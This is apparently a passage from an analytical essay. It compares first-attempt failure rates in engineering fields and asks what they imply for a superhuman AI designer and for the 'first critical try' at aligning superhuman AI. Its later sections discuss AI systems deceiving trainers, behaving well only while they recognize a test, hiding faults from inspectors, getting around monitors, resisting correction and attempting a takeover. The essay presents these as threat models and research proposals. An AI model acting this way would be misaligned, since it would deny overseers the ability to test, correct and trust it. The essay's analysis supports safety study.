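Their one check of the method was inconclusive. They scored the Centaur G-Prime, a 1980s rocket stage, at 4.2 out of 12 for human problems. To turn this into a probability, they divided the number of past failures with that score or less by the number of launches, which gave 16/359, or 4.5 percent. The stage later failed on one of its 15 counted flights, or 6.7 percent. The two figures are close, but the formula cannot give a result above 21/359 (5.8 percent), however badly managed a project is. With only 15 flights, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent. The problems they scored were mostly different from the ones that caused the actual failure, which they attribute to changes in the organizations responsible.

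Blame can also distort explanations of failure. A 2014 article in STRUCTURE magazine criticizes engineers for swinging between condemning "bad" colleagues, which makes every accident look avoidable, and describing failure as an inevitable part of progress. The article argues that everyone makes mistakes and that many failures involve no moral lapse.

### Mistakes and surprises in each field

Despite these problems, the evidence suggests that foreseeable errors cause more failures than real surprises do, at least in rockets, space probes and chips. It does not support a precise percentage for any field.

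Chips are the clearest case of foreseeable failure. Most of the logic errors that force respins are design mistakes, and engineers usually know about the physical effects that cause other respins. But a chip has so many possible states that even foreseeable errors can be hard to find.

In rockets, surprises probably cause less than half of failures. Even if every design failure and every unexplained failure in Go and colleagues' data was a surprise, surprises would account for only 46 percent of failures, and some of the design failures were surely ordinary mistakes. The share may be higher on first flights, because engineers have had less time to learn how the design behaves, but the data don't separate first flights from later ones.

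NASA lost three Mars probes in the 1990s, and the probable causes all count as foreseeable, although two remain unproven. The clearest exception among space probes is the InSight heat probe.

Bridges show how much the causes of failure depend on novelty. The surveys of ordinary structures attribute most failures to mistakes. Sibly and Walker's collapses more often involved a neglected effect, but they chose those collapses to illustrate that idea. Neither set shows how often surprises occur in bridges that go beyond past experience.

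Reactors have produced some of the most genuine surprises, such as xenon-135 and swelling steel. But most of their lost output came from leaks, broken tubes and faulty equipment. Engineers could expect such problems but couldn't predict where they would occur.

Pioneer chemical plants have the same problem on a larger scale. Blocked pipes are familiar in plants that handle powders, but engineers often cannot predict where the blockages will be, so many of these failures fall between a mistake and a surprise.

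## Whether superhuman designers would fail much less

If existing knowledge could have prevented most failures, a designer who overlooked nothing would succeed far more often. A superhuman designer is a hypothetical AI that reasons about engineering better than the best human teams but works only from available data. It could have compared every number in Ariane 5's guidance software with the planned trajectory, but it could not have looked up how the soil under InSight would behave, because nobody had measured it.

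### The argument that most failures would vanish

The optimistic argument has three premises: most failed first attempts contained an error that existing knowledge could have exposed, a superhuman designer would find nearly all such errors, and the people in charge would then correct them. If all three are true, most failures would disappear.

The claim about past failures has fair support for rockets, space probes and chips, although hindsight makes errors look easier to find than they were. The claim about the designer depends as much on its patience as on its brilliance. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. One person checking one thruster firing by hand could have caught the error that destroyed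 Mars Climate Orbiter. A team with Amodei's AI could check every firing, unit and assumption instead of guessing which few to check.

However, a million copies reviewing a design may all miss the same error. If they all learned from the same material, they may share the same wrong belief, just as Ariane 5's backup unit had the same fault as the active one because both ran the same software. Some errors, such as logic errors in a large chip, are also hard to find however much attention they get.

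The last step, in which people correct what the AI finds, depends on the organization. Managers could ignore a superhuman designer that only gives advice, just as the Soviet engineers who warned about the RBMK's control rods were ignored. Its warnings would be harder to ignore if they were nearly always right, but managers would first need a record of past warnings to judge it by. If it warned them of thousands of possible dangers without saying how likely each one was, they would be no better off than the leaders of the Trinity test, who had to decide whether two alarming results were real.

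Some writers expect a superhuman designer to foresee many of the surprises too. The best-known case for this is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that transmits about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half. The bits form a kind of picture, and another picture arrives every ten years. From these pictures alone, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' five-dimensional universe. Eventually people understand the senders well enough to deceive them.

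Yudkowsky argues that human scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what anyone can learn, since one bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits can therefore pick out one possibility from about a million equally likely ones (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and a single photograph contains millions of bits. This limit leaves an enormous amount of room to learn more from data than human scientists do. But he also concedes that a bit contains no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with, which matters more for engineering. A million pictures of Mars from orbit don't help a designer judge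 how firmly the soil sticks together half a metre down, unless that firmness changes something visible in the pictures.

### The argument that some failures would remain

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied to Yudkowsky in 2023, arguing mainly that observations have to suit the question. In Newton's theory two apples attract each other, but a video of them falling side by side doesn't show the attraction. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, it would move each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a smaller figure because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze would push the apples several billion times harder than they pull on each other.

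Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal agrees that an AI with the same experimental results could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did. He doubts it could have done so without those experiments.

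Yudkowsky could answer that an ordinary video shows much more than two apples, and that he claimed only that the AI would have general relativity among its hypotheses, not that it would know the theory was true. This difference matters to engineers because a suspicion can be reason enough to order a test, as it would have been at Tacoma Narrows and the Millennium Bridge. So even if titotal is right about what can be deduced, a designer that thinks of more possible dangers would still prevent some surprises, as long as it is allowed to test for them.

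Another objection comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially, which makes long-range prediction impossible. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, use the weather as an example. Beyond about ten days, detailed simulations predict the weather less accurately than a guess based on the local climate. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Quantum physics also limits how precise the measurements can be, so no amount of intelligence can extend the forecast indefinitely.

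Chaos probably explains few failures of first attempts, because engineers rarely need detailed forecasts of chaotic systems. A bridge designer needs to know how strong gusts get and how the deck responds to them, but not when a gust will arrive. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, although in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, similarly argues that a good planner would avoid any plan that depends on predicting something unpredictable.

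Heninger and Johnson remark in passing that a theory deserves trust only in the regimes where somebody has tested it, and this applies more directly to new designs. Moisseiff's use of deflection theory at Tacoma Narrows shows the danger of trusting a theory outside those regimes. A superhuman designer would probably be much better at noticing that it had left the tested range, but it would not necessarily know how its design would behave there.

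Amodei's view lies between the extremes. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. The limits he lists include how fast the outside world moves, the need for data, systems that are chaotic or similarly complex, legal and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. His example is particle physicists, who have many theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

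He also expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing better instruments. How much this helps a first attempt depends on how easily designers can get the missing data. A longer run of a small reactor would have revealed B Reactor's xenon problem within days, but measuring the soil at InSight's landing site would have required another spacecraft.

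A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, another LessWrong discussion, thinks nobody can be confident that such bottlenecks can't be bypassed. That may be right in the long run, but a measurement that arrives a year too late doesn't help a project with a fixed deadline.

### A model of the remaining failures

A simple calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Divide past failures by cause, and estimate what fraction of each kind a superhuman designer would prevent. The new failure rate is then

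*r* × [*s*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *q*₂) + *s*₃(1 − *q*₃)]

where *r* is the old failure rate, each *s* is one cause's share of the failures, and each *q* is the fraction of those failures that the designer prevents. The example below starts from the 28 percent failure rate of new rockets by experienced developers. The shares and the fractions are assumptions, not measurements.

| Cause | Assumed share of failures | Assumed fraction prevented | Fraction of all failures that remains |
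|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that existing knowledge could have exposed, including known dangers that nobody acted on | 60% | 95% | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030 |
| Faults in building and operation | 25% | 50% | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 |
| Surprises, including missing data about the environment | 15% | 10% | 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.290 |

The new failure rate is 0.28 × 0.29, or about 8 percent. A superhuman designer would prevent about seven in ten failures, but roughly one rocket in 12 would still fail on its first flight.

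Surprises would also cause a larger share of the remaining failures, 47 percent compared with 15 percent at the start of this example. Further progress at finding knowable errors would help very little, because a designer that caught all of them would still have a failure rate of 7 percent. Preventing 90 percent of the faults in building and operation, instead of half, would lower the rate further, to about 5 percent.

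The surveys of past failures sort causes slightly differently, so anyone using them has to decide where each survey category belongs. The next table uses the same three prevention fractions and changes only the shares.

| Basis for the shares | Knowable errors | Building and operation | Surprises | Remaining failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 60% | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| Williams and colleagues, if all human factors were knowable errors | 87% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
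| Frühwald's timber structures, if all other causes were surprises | 50% | 36% | 14% | 9% |
| Go and colleagues, if every design failure was a knowable error | 35% | 54% | 11% | 11% |
| Go and colleagues, if every design failure was a surprise | 0% | 54% | 46% | 19% |

The last two rows use the same 52 launches, but the remaining failure rate nearly doubles when the design failures move from one column to another. Neither extreme is likely, since those failures surely included both mistakes and surprises. The 3 percent figure is probably too low, because the human factors in that study include mistakes in following procedures, which a better designer could not always prevent.

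The starting rate for experienced developers is also uncertain because it comes from only 18 flights. The true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 51 percent, which would make the 8 percent result anywhere from 3 to 15 percent.

The calculation also assumes that each failure has a single cause. But a machine may have several serious faults, and removing one only lets it run until the next, as with Intuitive Machines' second Moon lander. If faults occur independently, it is more accurate to apply the reduction to the average number of faults per machine. For experienced rocket developers, multiplying the average of 0.33 fatal faults by 0.29 gives 0.095. The chance of at least one fatal fault is then 1 − e^(−0.095), or 9 percent, compared with 8 percent in the simpler calculation.

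That correction is small for experienced rocket developers but large where first attempts usually fail. Developers with no earlier success failed 73 percent of the time. If seven in ten faults were prevented, the simple formula predicts that this rate would fall to 21 percent, while the calculation that allows for several faults gives 32 percent. For the 2026 chip survey, in which 95 percent of projects needed a respin, the two methods give 28 and 58 percent.

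### What the model leaves out

The weakest assumption in the example is that the designer prevents 10 percent of surprises, because that share depends on more than the designer's intelligence. A designer that couldn't run physical tests might prevent fewer. One that could order any test might prevent most of them. It could choose the tests whose results would change the design most, and it might realize that a weakness in a fuel line wasn't showing up on the test stand because of the surrounding air. If it prevented half of all surprises, the failure rate in the example would fall from 8 to about 6 percent.

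A superhuman designer could also add margin where it was least sure of its calculations. Human engineers do this too, as DuPont did with B Reactor's spare fuel tubes, but often by rule of thumb, and at Trinity the safety margin was large enough only by luck. A designer that knew roughly how wrong its calculations might be, which is a different skill from getting them right, might put margin in the right places and save weight or money elsewhere.

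A designer can also avoid failures by declining to proceed. Suppose that 28 of 100 planned rockets would fail, and that the designer rejects 30 of the plans, including 20 that would have failed. Only 8 of the remaining 70 fail, or 11 percent, but no rocket has become any better, and ten that would have worked never fly. A comparison of human and superhuman designers would have to include the rejected projects, or the more cautious designer would look more skilful than it is.

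Other omissions make the estimate too optimistic. Customers might ask a better designer for harder things, as chip companies did when their verification tools improved. In the calculation with independent faults, the failure rate would return to 28 percent if the machine had about three and a half times as many opportunities for error, a modest increase in complexity for a designer supposed to be far better than any human team. The failure rate would then not have improved, even though customers would be getting machines that nobody could have built before.

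A superhuman designer might also add complexity that no person can check. Engineers can still test the resulting machine, but if it behaves strangely, they may not know which part to suspect. An inspector cannot recognize a bad weld in a structure whose purpose nobody understands. Another AI could review the design, but it might make the same errors. The designer could avoid part of this problem by preferring simple designs, if its customers would accept lower performance.

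### First tests of designs by AI and automated tools

Nobody has yet launched a rocket or opened a bridge designed by a superhuman AI, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of smaller objects that engineers designed automatically or with a lot of help from AI.

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a program called Noyron, which news reports often describe as AI. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, Noyron combines physics, engineering rules and manufacturing limits in one computational model, and turns a list of requirements into a design that a 3D printer can make. Noyron is therefore closer to existing engineering knowledge, automated, than to a new kind of reasoner.

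Its first engine ran for 3.5 seconds in June 2024 and produced about 500 kilograms of thrust, according to The National's *Dubai company successfully test fires 3D printed space rocket engine* (2024). TCT Magazine reports that before the test, some of those present worried that leftover metal powder was blocking the engine's very thin cooling channels. A blockage would have been a manufacturing fault, not a design fault, but it would still have ruined the engine. The University of Sheffield, a partner in the project, writes that Noyron designed the engine without human intervention, but it also credits its own team's guidance and experience with making the design work the first time. Both statements may be true if the guidance went into the program before it produced the design, but then the human experts deserve part of the credit.

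LEAP 71 later tested an aerospike, an engine whose exhaust flows along a central spike instead of inside a bell. This shape stays efficient at every altitude but is hard to cool. Fabbaloo's *Computational Engineering Breakthrough* reports that the engine worked on the first attempt and completed four firings without failure. The company then built two larger engines that burn methane, going from specifications to ignition in less than three weeks. The one with a conventional bell ran steadily. The methane aerospike reached full pressure, but trouble during start-up limited it to a single burn.

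Of these four designs, three worked as intended on their first test and one worked partly. That is a success rate of 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 30 to 95 percent. The sample is small and probably selected, since the results come from the company and its partners, who have an incentive to publicize successes. LEAP 71 says it fired about one engine a month over 18 months, each deliberately different from the others. A complete list of those firings and their outcomes would be much better evidence than the few that made the news.

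A short firing on a test stand is also easier than a flight. The Saturn V's first-stage engines had to run for about 150 seconds, and the weak fuel lines in its upper stages survived every ground test. LEAP 71 has since exhibited an aerospike designed for ten times the thrust of the methane one. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine*, the printer made it in one piece on the first attempt, in 289 hours. But only a firing can show whether the engine works.

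The company's account fits the view that experience of a regime matters. Its chief executive, Josefine Lissner, says Noyron's kerosene engines are now "first-time-right", and that the company is close to the same with methane, whose density changes much more with temperature and pressure. Her co-founder, Lin Kayser, says that firing the engines produces data "that can only be obtained in the real world". Because both have a commercial reason to praise the program, Kayser's admission that some data must come from tests is more convincing than their praise.

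A student competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested general AI assistants in a similar way. In the JARVIS Challenge of early 2026, 31 undergraduates had four weeks to design and build small jet engines with AI as their main design partner, according to The News International's *Can AI design jet engine?* (2026). MIT's aerospace department set a target of 50 to 100 pounds of thrust and five 60-second runs. Staff supervised safety but gave only minimal design help. The winning team of five tested its engine successfully, according to MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026).

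This shows that students with AI can build a working jet engine quickly. It doesn't show how much the AI raised their chance of success, because that would require a comparison with similar teams working to the same deadline without it. Small jet engines are also familiar machines, so the students were working in a tested regime even though the task was new to them. Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI speeds up the work substantially but that engineering judgement still decides the outcome. He also found that manufacturing, not design or analysis, limited how fast the work went. If that is true of larger projects, a faster designer would finish the drawings early and then wait for parts. A team could use the time for more tests, though a company short of money might start building sooner.

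Protein design offers larger samples, because a laboratory can make and test many proteins at once. In 2025 the American company Chai Discovery reported that 16 percent of the antibodies designed by its AI model, Chai-2, stuck to their targets in a first round of laboratory tests. The company tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets, and for half of the targets, at least one design stuck. These are the company's own results, and sticking to a target is only an early step towards a useful drug.

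If each design had an independent 16 percent chance of working, a set of 20 would contain at least one success for 97 percent of targets (1 − 0.84²⁰), but the actual figure was about 50 percent. Some targets must have been much harder than others for this model, so the designs for them tended to fail together. Similarly, making more versions of a machine protects against failure less than it seems to if they are all based on the same misunderstanding.

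### Why benchmark scores do not answer the question

AI developers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known ways to score an answer. A high score can show that a system knows a lot of engineering, but it is a poor guide to how often a new machine designed by that system would work the first time.

Many tests let an AI system try the same problem more than once. If it solves a problem on 20 percent of its tries and the tries are independent, ten tries will include at least one success 89 percent of the time. Repeated tries help when someone can easily tell the good answer from the others, for example by running a program's tests. A team that can launch only one rocket has to pick one design in advance, so its chance of success may be closer to 20 percent than to 89.

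A benchmark also needs known answers or a reliable way to check them, so the information needed to solve its problems already exists somewhere. For a machine in an untested regime, some of the necessary information may not exist until the machine runs. In 1944, a system could have answered every textbook question about reactors without knowing how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons.

Using a simulator in place of an answer key leaves a similar problem, because a simulator tests a design only against the effects its programmers included. Ariane 5's simulated flights left out the real guidance units, so they did not reveal the fault that destroyed the rocket.

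We could test directly whether superhuman designers fail less by recording their predictions before first tests and counting every result. For each new machine, the designer would state how likely it was to work and what could go wrong, and an outsider would keep the list so that nobody could leave out the failures. This would also show whether the designer knew when a task was beyond its abilities. If it gave 20 machines each a 90 percent chance of working, about 18 should work.

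Such a comparison would take a long time with rockets. Researchers would need about 55 first flights from each kind of designer to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an 8 percent failure rate from a 28 percent one by the usual statistical standard. Companies and agencies around the world made only 40 first flights of new rockets between 2010 and March 2025. A run of early successes would settle the question sooner, since developers with a 28 percent failure rate would succeed ten times in a row only about 4 percent of the time. The comparison would be faster with engines, chips and small chemical plants, because a laboratory can build many of them and survive the failures.

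## What the records imply for aligning superhuman AI

Aligning an AI means giving it goals that lead it to do what people want, even if nobody can force it to. A laboratory can try again after an engine or chip fails, but if the first superhuman AI able to overpower humanity turned against people, there might be nobody left to try again. Some writers on AI risk look to space probes and reactors to judge how that first attempt at alignment might go.

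### How engineering entered the debate

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. One is that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI is capable enough for a mistake to be fatal. He thought ordinary science could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But good methods can take a long time to find. For decades, researchers built neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, with a complicated function that worked badly in networks with many layers. A much simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero, works better. Yudkowsky expects the first dangerous AI to depend on similarly immature methods.

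Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added examples from engineering in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes their chapter comparing alignment with three fields. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch. In a reactor, a chain reaction can grow faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be small. In computer security, defenders have to block every unusual opening an intelligent attacker might find, and with AI the attacker might be the system they are trying to control. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that aligning superhuman AI is far beyond humanity's present knowledge and skill.

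### Inaccessibility, novelty and ruin

On 4 May 2026, Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The post describes three properties that make a project harder and illustrates each with a disaster.

Viking 1 illustrates inaccessibility, because a software update cut the radio link through which controllers could have repaired the lander. Yudkowsky compares such a repair mechanism to an aircraft's wings, which hold the plane up but do not make it weightless, so it falls if they fail.

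His example of novelty is Mars Observer. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics. This helped, but no test had reproduced the eleven-month flight, during which propellant probably leaked past the valves.

His example of ruin is the Maginot Line, the forts France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give France time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to win, and France had no chance to build a better line.

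Yudkowsky thinks the first AI able to overpower humanity will combine all three difficulties. It will be new, because researchers can safely experiment only on AIs whose failures they would survive. He compares relying on such experiments to lending somebody ten dollars to see whether to trust them with a billion. The AI may also be out of reach, because it could resist correction, and if it kills everyone, nobody can try again.

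Clever safeguards reduce these difficulties but don't eliminate them. Some people propose building several superhuman AIs that would keep each other in check. Yudkowsky expects this to fail, and he argues more generally that however good the scheme is, people get no second chance if it goes wrong. This remains true even though the project consists of many small steps. Similarly, the founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but they usually get only one chance to make the company succeed.

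Yudkowsky also argues that good engineers turn down projects they don't understand. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. He believes that people understand the inner workings of AI even less than they understand ageing. He compares AI developers to alchemists, who had many working recipes but could not explain them.

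### Learning from failures that are not fatal

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the original argument, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment beforehand. The two claims are separate because, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out, people might get only one chance to deflect an asteroid on course to hit Earth, but with enough warning they could practise on harmless ones first.

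Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments. They can deliberately create small examples of alignment failures and study in advance how an AI might behave well only to deceive its trainers. He also expects developers to keep training AIs as they gradually become more capable, so that no method has to work across one enormous jump in capability. Before AIs become catastrophically dangerous, they could speed up alignment research by suggesting ideas and finding flaws in them.

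Sam Marks, another researcher, argues that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise says people can learn from failures that do not end humanity, for example by catching an AI that tries to seize power. In the discussion of the 2026 post, Marks accepts there will be critical tries but expects preparation with weaker AIs to reduce the risk substantially. He thinks the size of the reduction depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones.

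Some alignment failures may not be dangerous on this scale. One commenter distinguishes an AI that schemes to gain power from one that cheats at its tasks or behaves erratically in unfamiliar situations. If most failures are the milder kind, people will have many chances to correct them.

Yudkowsky answers that people can learn something and still not learn enough. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes, which is why Mars Observer got as far as it did, but the mission still failed. He denies ever saying that people should solve alignment by theory alone.

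Both sides therefore value experiments, and several commenters say the real dispute is over how much of what researchers learn from weaker AIs will hold for stronger ones. One of them complains that Yudkowsky offers no argument that would settle how much will. Kraus similarly objects that the book does not make clear why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs too powerful to stop.

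The formula that Cross and Vesely use for new rockets shows how much depends on this. Adapted to AI, it becomes

risk = (1 − *f*)*p*₀ + *f**p*ₑ

where *p*₀ is the risk if all earlier experience applies, *pₑ* is the risk if none does, and *f* is the fraction of the experience that does not carry over. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p*₀ is 5 percent and *p*ₑ is 60 percent. If *f* is 0.2, the risk is 16 percent, and if *f* is 0.9, it is about 55 percent. Two people could agree on everything except *f* and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to go ahead. Nobody has measured any of these three numbers for AI.

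Gradual progress alone does not make *f* small. A commenter imagines scientists who fear that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and so first test bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful. They would learn little about the large bomb from these tests unless they had reason to expect warning signs in the smaller explosions.

### Several critical tries

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in the same discussion that being a first try is a matter of degree. Launching a proven spacecraft with a new crew is barely a first try, while sending the first rocket into space very much is. He thinks the first AIs that could take over will differ from their predecessors in important ways. One difference, which has no parallel in rocketry, is that an AI may recognize a test and behave well only until it ends.

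Kokotajlo also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. He guesses that people would have about a two in three chance of passing a single critical try if their only other problem were the usual optimism about their own projects. If the results were independent, the chance of passing two such tries would be (2/3)², or 44 percent, and the chance of passing five would be 13 percent. After allowing for competition, secrecy and poor understanding of AI, he puts the chance that companies lose control under their current plans at 80 or 90 percent. These are his personal estimates and are not based on a count of past cases.

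The outlook is better if each success makes the next try safer. If the risk starts at one in three and halves each time, the chance of passing five tries is 48 percent, and it never falls below about 47 percent however many follow. But another commenter points out that if the risk fell more slowly, in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the try, a failure would eventually be certain.

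Marks expects only a limited number of rounds before people can hand the problem to AIs that will deal with it properly. Yudkowsky agrees that a sufficiently capable AI could easily align its successor. He would count it as a victory if people built AIs that could stabilize the world and would notice when they could not align the next system. They disagree about whether people can get that far safely.

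Kokotajlo suggests running realistic tests that an AI does not recognize as tests, so that the critical try is less of a first try. He also suggests monitoring, backup safeguards and rewards for AIs that cooperate, to make a failure less likely to be fatal. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI, might also let researchers catch a problem before it is too late. A sceptic in the discussion replies that a company afraid of its competitors would keep going anyway.

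In several role-playing exercises at the AI Futures Project, AIs warned executives that they could not reliably align the next models, and the executives overruled them. Such exercises show what the participants find plausible, not what real executives would do. But in a real case, the Soviet authorities left the RBMK's control rods unchanged after their own engineers had warned them.

### The AI's own first attempt

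An AI that tried to seize power would also be doing so for the first time. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post point out that Germany's attack in 1940 was a one-shot attempt too, and it worked. In a contest, one side can win by making fewer mistakes than the other.

This is a serious objection, because the limits on a superhuman designer also apply to a superhuman AI plotting a takeover. It would have no data on how governments and companies respond to a real attempt, and it could not rehearse one at full scale. Anyone who expects even brilliant designers to fail in untested conditions should expect some takeover plans to fail for the same reason.

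One participant replies that a game of chess against a baby is also a one-shot contest, but nobody would worry about losing. Another objects that chess has fixed rules, whereas human society is complex and often irrational. How much the AI's inexperience matters therefore depends on how far ahead of people it is, and the first AI capable of a takeover might be only slightly ahead.

The AI might also get several attempts, since it could try another plan if one failed without anyone noticing. One commenter guesses that it would have between 10 and 1,000 chances, but gives no data. An AI could also wait until it had a large margin for error, though its developers might replace it in the meantime. People benefit from its failures only if they detect them and respond well. One commenter fears that companies would treat a series of clumsy attempts as ordinary security problems, while later AIs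 learned from them how to succeed. Even an unsuccessful attempt could kill many people.

### How well the analogy fits

The pessimists' strongest evidence is that engineers failed even when they knew the physics. The core of the BN-350 reactor behaved almost exactly as calculated, but its steam generators failed. AI developers have much less to go on because, as Kraus explains, training sets billions of numbers inside a language model, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave. If developers understand their product less well than reactor engineers did, surprises will probably cause a larger share of their failures, and intelligence alone is least able to prevent failures of that kind.

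Beginners have also failed often. A former aerospace engineer in the 2026 discussion reports that until about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats (very small satellites, often built by students) never made contact or went silent within days. New rocket developers failed on 73 percent of their first flights.

Optimists can point out that experienced developers failed on only 28 percent of their first-of-a-kind projects, and that the Curiosity rover and the Webb telescope succeeded even though nobody could have repaired them. Yudkowsky chose his examples because they failed, so they are not evidence of how often such projects fail.

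Yudkowsky's examples are also weaker evidence for the limits of testing than they seem. Tests on Earth could have caught the update that ended Viking 1's mission. If a leak destroyed Mars Observer, tests could probably have revealed that danger too. He also mentions Chernobyl, but Soviet engineers had found the fault in its control rods before the accident.

That is good news only if AI companies run the tests and act on the results, and Christiano is pessimistic about this. People usually solve technical problems by building something, watching it fail and correcting it. But he thinks companies can probably sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

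The successful projects also had advantages that AI developers may lack. NASA could postpone Webb's launch and unfold the telescope on the ground, and its parts had no goals that could lead them to behave differently in a test. Margin helped several first attempts succeed, as when DuPont added a third more fuel tubes to B Reactor, but it is hard to say what margin would mean for an AI's goals, and nobody knows how to make an AI more honest than it needs to be. The nearest equivalent may be to limit what the AI can do. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could monitor more capable AIs for signs of malice. Like the spare tubes, such limits could help whatever the cause of the problem, but only if the AI could not get around them.

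None of the failure rates for rockets can be used as the probability that alignment will fail. Even the right comparison group among rocket developers is unclear. The builders of the first superhuman AI may look like an experienced team because they will have trained many weaker AIs. But Ariane 5's guidance units also had an excellent record until they flew a trajectory they had not been designed for. A superhuman AI might also hide its faults from inspectors, which a rocket cannot do, and its failure might prevent anyone from building another, which a rocket's failure rarely does. The 73 and 28 percent figures show that experience can matter a great deal, but they cannot be used to determine whether experience with weaker AIs is the right kind.

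### Evidence that lessons carry over

The most useful observation would be a series of accurate predictions about stronger AIs, based only on experiments with weaker ones. Suppose researchers develop a method that stops weaker AIs from deceiving their users. Before a stronger AI is ready, they publish a forecast of how often it will deceive people when they use the same method on it. They then apply the method unchanged and test the AI in situations it cannot distinguish from real opportunities to gain by deception. If such forecasts remained accurate over several generations, including those in which AIs acquired new abilities, that would be good evidence that lessons from weaker AIs carry over to stronger ones. If the method failed on each new generation, that would be evidence that they do not.

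It would be hard to keep the AI from recognizing the test. Researchers could check their methods on strong AIs they had trained to secretly misbehave. If the methods missed this known misbehaviour, a clean result for any other AI would be weak evidence that it behaved well.

They would also need many trials. If an AI behaves well in all of *n* independent trials that resemble real use, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 1,000 cases of misbehaviour in a million opportunities.

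Reactors show why researchers should also understand the cause of the behaviour they measure. X-10, the pilot reactor for B Reactor, already contained a little xenon. If physicists had measured its effect there and understood its source, they could have calculated how much worse it would be at higher power. The RBMK was harder to predict, because tests on a fresh core would have misled physicists about how an old one behaved. Deception by AI could follow either pattern. It might grow steadily as AIs become more capable, in which case researchers could measure it early. Or a weak AI might behave honestly because it expects people to catch any deception, and begin to deceive them only when it expects to succeed.
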